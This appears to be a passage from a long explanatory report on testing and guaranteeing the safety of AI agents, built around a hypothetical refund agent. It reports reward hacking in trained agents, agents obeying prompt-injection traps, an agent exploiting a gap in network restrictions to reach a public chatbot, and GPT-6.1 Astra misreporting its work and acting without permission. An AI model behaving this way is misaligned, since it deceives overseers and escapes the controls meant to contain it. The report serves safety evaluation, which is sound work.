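A test by the password manager company 1Password seems to contradict these results. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 workplace scenarios with traps such as a link to a fake login page. Eight models ran each scenario three times without help and three times with a 1,200-word security guide. With the guide, critical failures, such as giving a password to an attacker, fell from 287 to 10. The article's introduction gives different figures, with six models and a fall from 65 to 2, but Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* also reports eight models. Both sets of figures give a reduction of about 97%.

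The guide helped the strongest model least in percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 92.4% to 98.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 34.9% to 94.8%. But Opus 4.6 had little room to improve, and the guide closed 78% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 92% for Gemini. In GuardianAgentBench, the instructions closed less than 2% of the gap for Opus 4.5, even though it had far more room to improve.

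The two sets of instructions differ in content, which probably explains much of this. The 1Password guide contains specific procedures, such as checking who controls a web address before opening the link. Without the guide, Opus 4.6 typed a real password into a fake page and only then pointed out that the address was suspicious. It already had the knowledge it needed, and the guide made it apply that knowledge earlier. In GuardianAgentBench, Opus 4.5 most often failed by leaving out a necessary tool call, which safety advice would do little to fix.

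The guide also had an advantage because the same company wrote the scenarios. It doesn't mention any scenario, but its rules fit the traps closely. In one scenario, every model without the guide forwarded meeting notes that contained passwords. One of the guide's rules is to read content before sharing it, and with the guide, six of the eight models reliably refused to forward the notes. The guide might help less against traps that somebody else designed.

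The two tests also score caution differently. GuardianAgentBench gives no credit to an agent that stops before finishing a task it should complete. 1Password's scoring rewards warnings and refusals, so a guide that made agents suspicious of everything could do well on it. Meller reports no rate of over-blocking.

The shop could find out which explanation matters for its own agent by testing four versions on the same requests: with no safeguard, with a guide, with a guardrail, and with both. Staff who have not read the guide should write the malicious requests, and most of the requests should be for ordinary refunds.

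### Overoptimisation of a learned reward

More training can also undo the benefit of a safety technique. If a developer trains an agent on scores from a reward model, those scores can keep rising while the agent's real behaviour first improves and then gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model's score, called the proxy score, and tracked both the proxy score and the true score.

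They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their original values. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

They also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There, the true score followed

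R(d) = d(α − βd).

In both formulas, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty for change in RLAIF. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the reward model's errors outweigh that gain sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held at 60,000.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). In a hypothetical example, α is 1, β is 0.5, and the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of distance.

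| Distance d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 8.0 | −0.32 |

The agent performs best at a distance of 2.7, and beyond about 7.4 it performs worse than before training. A developer who watched only the proxy score would miss this decline, because that score rises steadily throughout.

Larger reward models and more data led to higher true scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early, and did not improve the true score at a given distance from that model.

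Developers can also collect fresh labels and train a new reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this in k equal stages adds βd ln k to the true score. In the example, at a distance of 4, four stages would raise the true score from 1.23 to 4.0. The researchers assume, but did not test, that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up.

### What later studies found

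Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The overoptimization formula from reinforcement learning fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments as the true score.

More recent experiments found the same divergence in agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) put language models in small simulated worlds with two scores, one that the agent sees and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, training on the visible score raised it, but the hidden score stalled or fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine quickly, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. In SpecBench,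 giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not close the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, and the worst gaps often grew.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) restricts training updates to directions learned from clean data, and reports that this substantially delays reward hacking. A tester who stops too early could mistake a delay for prevention, so training should continue well past the point where an agent trained without the technique starts reward hacking.

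Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the largest achievable improvement in the true score grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Letting K grow beyond about log M therefore brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which increases the achievable improvement by only 12%. Doubling the improvement achievable with 10,000 comparisons would require quadrupling log M, which takes 10¹⁶ comparisons.

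The researchers tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true scores. The formula fitted very well (R² = 0.992 for their smallest reward model), but growth in proportion to log M fitted that model almost as well (0.990). Under that alternative, doubling the improvement achieved with 10,000 comparisons would take 100 million. At 30 seconds each, people would need about 830,000 hours instead of 83. Under either formula, people can't label enough comparisons to keep up with ever more optimisation. However, Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a model on the reward.

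### Rankings from older or smaller models

Some results carry over between models. The guardrail in GuardianAgentBench beat the instructions on all six models, and the training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents discovered also worked on larger models. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true score at almost the same distance. But they tried only those two sizes and warn that the pattern may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

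A technique can keep working and still stop being worth its drawbacks. On AgentDyn, DRIFT sacrificed far more completed tasks for each attack it prevented on GPT-5-mini than on GPT-4o, because the newer model rarely obeyed the attacks anyway. If the shop relied on a ranking from GPT-4o, it would install a defence that its newer model hardly needs.

Small models can also fail to show the problem being tested. In the test environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, together with a measurable ability to reason about what the automatic grader would accept. Tests on smaller models there could not distinguish a technique that prevents cheating from one that does nothing.

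Greater capability can also remove accidental safety. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's simulated worlds, a model scored well for not resisting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown square for an object to collect. A model that understood the square might avoid it. Safeguards that depend on observing a model can also weaken. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its newest model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although other safety measures had improved.

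Adding a safeguard can also change which model is best. In 1Password's test, Gemini 3 Flash ranked third of eight models without the guide and first with it. The two rankings were still fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.76. With the guide, all eight scores were within 4.6 points of each other, and the test had only 30 scenarios, so much of the new order could be noise. The shop should test each model with the safeguard it plans to use.

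Results from small or old models are most useful for deciding what to test next. The shop could try ten techniques on a cheap model, discard those that clearly fail, and run the best three on the model it will deploy, with no safeguard as a fourth option. If it tests several model sizes and the techniques rank differently on the largest, it should rely on that ranking.

### When to retest

The shop should repeat the full comparison whenever it changes something the result depends on, such as the agent's model, tools or instructions, or the model behind any guardrail or judge. It should also do so after a large increase in the length of tasks or the amount of training.

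Each new test needs both old and new attacks. For its latest model, OpenAI reran attacks found in earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

The shop still needs to test regularly when it has changed nothing, because customers and fraudsters change their behaviour and a supplier may replace a model without notice. Suppose the agent's normal unsafe rate is 1% and the shop tests 300 fresh requests every month, so it expects about three failures. If it investigates whenever there are seven or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months, or about once every two and a half years. If the unsafe rate rises to 3%, the shop has about a 79% chance of detecting the change in the first month and a 96% chance of detecting it within two.

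At 100,000 requests a month, each month of delay would mean about 2,000 extra failures. If each failure were a $40 overpayment, a month's delay would cost about $80,000, so the shop could easily justify a larger test or a weekly one. If the failures leaked bank details, even a weekly test would be too slow, and the shop would need a safeguard that limits the damage from the first failure.

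## Comparing tested techniques with techniques that carry guarantees

A limit built into the shop's payment software can cap the damage from a failure, whichever model runs the agent. The cap is proven, so the shop doesn't have to measure it again when it changes models. But it applies only to the kinds of damage the limit covers.

### What a refund limit proves

Suppose the shop stops its agent from splitting large refunds by adopting a new rule, that unapproved refunds on any one order may not add up to more than $50. For each order, the payment tool stores T, the total refunded so far without approval. When the agent requests an unapproved refund of x dollars, the tool takes three steps:

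1. It locks the order's record so that no other request can read or change it.
2. It checks that x is positive and that T + x is at most 50. If either check fails, it returns an error and unlocks the record.
3. Otherwise, it adds x to T, sends the payment and unlocks the record.

T starts at zero. Each accepted refund leaves it at 50 or less, and each rejected one leaves it unchanged, so T never exceeds 50. This guarantee has three parts, and each can fail.

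| Part | In the shop | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Unapproved refunds on one order total at most $50 | A false claim for $45 complies with the rule |
| Model of the environment | The payment tool is the agent's only way to pay | Someone gives the agent a second tool that issues gift cards |
| Code | The lock, the check and the payment | Without the lock, two $45 refunds requested at the same moment could both find T at zero and both go through |

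The rule would still let the agent improperly pay $50 on each of 100,000 orders a month, a monthly loss of $5 million. The proof limits the size of each loss, but the shop needs tests to estimate how often losses will happen.

### Rules that code can enforce

Few agent benchmarks contain rules precise enough to prove anything about. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents that use tools. Of these, 68 (85%) either state no requirements (49) or give only broad goals (19), such as refusing "anything unsafe" without saying what is unsafe. In AgentHarm, for example, agents are expected to refuse to forge a passport but are never told to put safety before obedience. Only seven benchmarks state requirements that can be checked against the agent's actions, and the remaining five were unclear.

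The researchers then examined the rules for three benchmarks to see how many of those rules ordinary code could enforce. τ²-Bench covers an airline's customer service, and CAR-bench covers a car's voice assistant. MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, had no safety rules, so the researchers used language models to write some.

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable in code | Share |
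|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). For instance, the cancellation tool can compare the customer's number with the ticket owner's, or the software can require the customer to confirm. The other five need code that tracks the order of actions or the movement of information.

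The 74% total is rough because language models wrote the rules that almost half the requirements come from. The researchers couldn't write the checks for ten of the enforceable medical requirements themselves because they lacked the medical knowledge, such as which dosage units suit which drug.

Most of the requirements that code can't enforce concern the agent's tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. A developer can sometimes replace one of these with a cruder rule that code can enforce. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the offer until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would then also block the offer for a customer who writes "I want money for the delay".

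Finally, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks. In both cases, the agent's instructions contained all the rules. The table shows the results as percentages of tasks.

| Test | Model | Number of tasks | Rule broken, no checks | Completed, no checks | Completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 50 | 52 | 36 | 48 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 50 | 20 | 68 | 70 |
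| Car | GPT-5 | 100 | 21 | 59 | 72 |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 300 | 23 | 59 | 67 |
| Medical records, hostile user | GPT-5 | 50 | 62 | not measured | not measured |

With the medical benchmark's original, more general tools, the agent broke a rule in 39% of ordinary tasks and 78% of hostile ones. Across all the tests without checks, the violation rate therefore ranged from 20% to 78%.

With the checks, the paper reports a violation rate of zero throughout. The researchers inferred this rate from the design instead of measuring it, since the code rejects every call that breaks an enforceable rule. The rate holds only if the code is correct, and it excludes rules that code can't enforce. CAR-bench's own compliance measure covers all its rules and relies partly on a model judge. It rose from 83% to 97%, so about three runs in 100 still broke a rule.

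Some of the checks also depend on information the agent supplies. In the airline test, the agent gives the cancellation tool a user number, and the tool checks that the number matches the ticket's owner. A match doesn't prove that the customer in the conversation is that user. Agents sometimes invent identifiers, so the shop should take the customer's number from the login system instead.

Completion rates rose in every comparison, but only some of the gains are statistically significant. The gain in the car test is significant (p < 0.01), but the airline gains are not (p = 0.18 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for GPT-5, which completed one more task). The medical gain is significant compared with the tools in the table, but not compared with the original tools, with which the agent completed 64% of tasks. The results give no sign that the checks reduce usefulness, although a test with 50 tasks could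 easily miss a small loss.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a rejected call comes back with an explanation, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. CaMeL, which completed no tasks on AgentDyn, fixes the agent's whole plan in advance, whereas these checks leave the planning to the agent. The study did not include a language model as a guardrail, so it doesn't measure how much safer checks written in code are than a model that checks the same calls.

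### Narrow and general agents

These results apply to agents with a fixed job and a short list of tools. The airline agent has 16 tools, so an engineer can check how each one could do harm. A general-purpose agent that controls a screen and keyboard could make a payment through a bank's website or through a program it writes itself. A check on its mouse clicks would have to determine what every click would do.

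In the review, 5 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents have checkable rules that apply to all their tasks, but none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents do. Hong and colleagues don't consider writing new rules for each task a good solution, because few users could state precise rules for every request and a model that wrote the rules could make mistakes.

An agent can also stop being narrow when it gets new tools. If the shop gives its refund agent a web browser, the payment tool may no longer be the only way to pay, and the proof no longer applies. To keep the guarantee, the shop would have to block the browser from every site that can move its money.

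### Probabilistic shielding

A proof can also limit the probability of harm. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed a shield, a component that restricts an agent's choice of actions both during and after training. It keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below a chosen limit p. The method has four steps:

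1. For each state s, calculate β(s), the lowest achievable probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise, it is the smallest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′), where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The calculation must not underestimate β, because the shield would then permit too much risk.
2. Give the agent a risk allowance q, which starts at p.
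3. Before each action, have the agent assign a new allowance to every state that might follow. The average of these allowances, weighted by the probability of each state, can't exceed q, and no state can get less than its β.
4. Train the agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm under these restrictions.

Suppose the agent's risk allowance is 1%, and an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state where the lowest achievable risk is 5%. That state uses up 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, so the agent can take the action if the other possible outcomes use no more than the remaining 0.5%. If the lowest achievable risk in that state were 20%, it would use up 2%. The agent could then choose the action at most half the time, and only if it had a riskless alternative for the other half.

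The proof uses the average allowance, which starts at p and cannot rise under the rules. An agent in an unsafe state must have an allowance of 1, because β is 1 there. The agent therefore cannot reach unsafe states with a probability greater than p, because the average allowance would then exceed p.

The researchers compared PPO with a shield against ordinary PPO and two constrained methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, in six simulated environments. The limits on risk ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In two of them, the agent has to get past a field of lava, and each move has a 4% chance of going in the wrong direction. The largest environment, based on Pacman, has more than 100,000 states even without the coins, which the researchers could leave out of the safety calculation because they don't affect safety.

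The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. It learned a little more slowly than ordinary PPO in most of them and much more slowly in the lava environments, where an agent that ignores safety can take the direct route. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraint but earned much less reward. When the researchers relaxed the limit to 50%, CPO found the best policy in two environments, though more slowly than the shielded agent, and PPO-Lagrangian didn't find it in any. They repeated this experiment only three times.

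All the methods faced the same environments, but the shield started with the exact probability of every dangerous outcome, while the constrained methods had to learn about danger by encountering it. The researchers also set PPO-Lagrangian's initial multiplier to 10 everywhere, although reaching the goal in the lava environments earned only 1 point. This may have made the agent too cautious to find the goal. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing the risks in advance, but it is weaker evidence about which method is better when nobody knows them.

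The proof assumes a finite number of states, correct labels for the unsafe ones, and known probabilities for everything that affects safety. If a probability is wrong, the real risk can exceed the proven limit even though the proof contains no error. Suppose an agent takes ten risky actions, each with a 0.1% chance of harm according to the model, for a total risk of about 1%. If the real chance is 0.3% per action, the total risk is about 3%.

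The refund agent doesn't meet these assumptions. Customers can write anything, nobody knows the probability that a given receipt is false, and fraudsters can change that probability. The shop could leave the conversation out of the shield's model, as the researchers left out Pacman's coins, and track only the amount refunded and any approvals. But then nothing in the model would be random, and the shield would do the same job as the refund limit.

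Testing can give a similar limit without any model of how harm occurs. By the rule of three, 300 runs with no harm give an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of harm, with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to the agent tested and to requests like those in the test, while the shield's limit covers every policy the agent might learn, including the ones it tries early in training.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

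Researchers disagree about how far such guarantees can extend. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to combine a specification, a world model and a verifier. It responds to several objections, many of them from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

Dickson argues that a proof can apply only to a simplified model of the world. For example, the Perseverance lander's guarantee was only that its onboard software would run as designed. It did not cover the landing on Mars, or the software's behaviour if a transistor failed. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine doesn't show that any particular machine matches the proof's description.

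Proponents of guarantees reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, engineers can still prove that a part which tolerates 50 degrees won't overheat. A monitor can also compare the real system with the model and switch the system to a more cautious mode when they diverge. Cryptographic methods could link a proof to a particular system, although the hardware would still have to be trustworthy.

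Another objection is that proofs may cover only short periods. The defenders point to a design with two controllers, an advanced one and a simple backup. The verifier only has to prove that the backup could still recover the situation over the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. The shop could copy this idea by holding each refund for a day so that staff can cancel it.

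These replies show that useful guarantees are possible with imperfect knowledge, but a cautious model can prohibit a lot. The defenders acknowledge that a DNA screening system built this way would reject some helpful gene therapies along with dangerous viruses. In the shop, a cautious rule might treat every receipt as false until the courier confirms it. If couriers fail to answer about 10% of genuine claims, the rule will block about 10% of legitimate refunds. The shop would still need evidence, from outside the proof, that the couriers' records are accurate.

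The case against relying on tests alone is also strong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access.

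A proof might not have prevented those failures, since a specification can omit a danger just as a test can. But a rule can stop unforeseen failures if they all require an action that the rule controls. The refund limit would hold whether the agent misread an order, followed instructions in a malicious receipt or failed in some new way. No similar limit could stop the agent from misleading a customer, because it can do that in any message.

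The defenders accept much of this. They recommend the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but do not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. They also suggest combining it with current methods. For agents like the shop's, the two sides therefore disagree less in practice than it seems. The shop can use proofs for payments and data access, and it needs tests for conversation and judgment.

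### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case combines both kinds of evidence in one argument to support a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risks, so the owner first has to decide which risks are acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories, the first being that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. The paper is about far larger harms than bad refunds, but the shop can similarly argue that its agent cannot pay more than $50 on an order.

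Suppose the shop wants to run the agent for three months and will accept losses of up to $25,000 a month. The agent will handle 100,000 claims a month, each for $50 or less, and larger claims will go straight to staff. The agent has no access to bank details. The numbers below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can't refund more than $50 on an order | Proof and review of the payment code | The agent may have another way to pay |
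| 2. Mistakes cost at most $5,000 a month | No improper payments in 3,000 fresh test requests, so the rate is probably below 0.1% | Next month's requests may be different |
| 3. Fraud costs about $1,400 a month | Adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time, and the shop receives about 100 malicious claims a month | **Weakest step:** the number of malicious claims could rise quickly |
| 4. The shop will notice a surge in fraud within about a week | Staff audit 500 random refunds a week and stop the agent if three or more are improper | Staff may not recognise a good forgery |

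If the first three claims are correct, the shop will lose at most about $6,400 a month. The third is the weakest because it depends on what fraudsters decide to do. If someone shared a successful attack and malicious claims rose to 5,000 a month, about 1,400 of them would succeed and cost the shop $70,000.

The fourth claim is meant to limit this damage. During such a surge, about 1.5% of refunds would be improper, and the weekly audit would have a 98% chance of finding at least three. The audit would raise a false alarm in less than 3% of ordinary weeks. A surge that staff stopped after one week would cost about $16,000, keeping the month's total below $25,000.

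This calculation assumes that staff recognise every improper refund in the audit. If they recognised only a third, the chance of detecting the surge in the first week would fall to about 46%. The shop should therefore test staff by including some known forgeries in the audit before the trial starts. If staff miss most of them, the shop should lower the $50 limit or hold payments for longer. It can use the safety case to see which numbers would change.

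### OpenAI's safety cases and GPT-6.1 Astra

AI developers have begun to use safety cases for much more capable systems. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports on guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. They cover safeguards for training the model to act as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Under the guidelines, for example, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress.

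OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they are not an argument that a finished model is safe to deploy.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the process to deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. Software and networks enforce this rule, much like the refund limit, and it depends on the same kind of assumption, that the agent has no other way out.

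That assumption had already failed in September, when an agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and it monitors all internal models that use tools.

Also in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

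Tests are well suited to showing that a model should be held back, because the developer needs only enough observed failures to justify that decision. Deciding to release the model also depends on failures that the tests may have missed.

The report gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was or what result would have been good enough. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. If it uses the tests the model failed to guide that training, it will need new tests to find out whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to pass the old ones.
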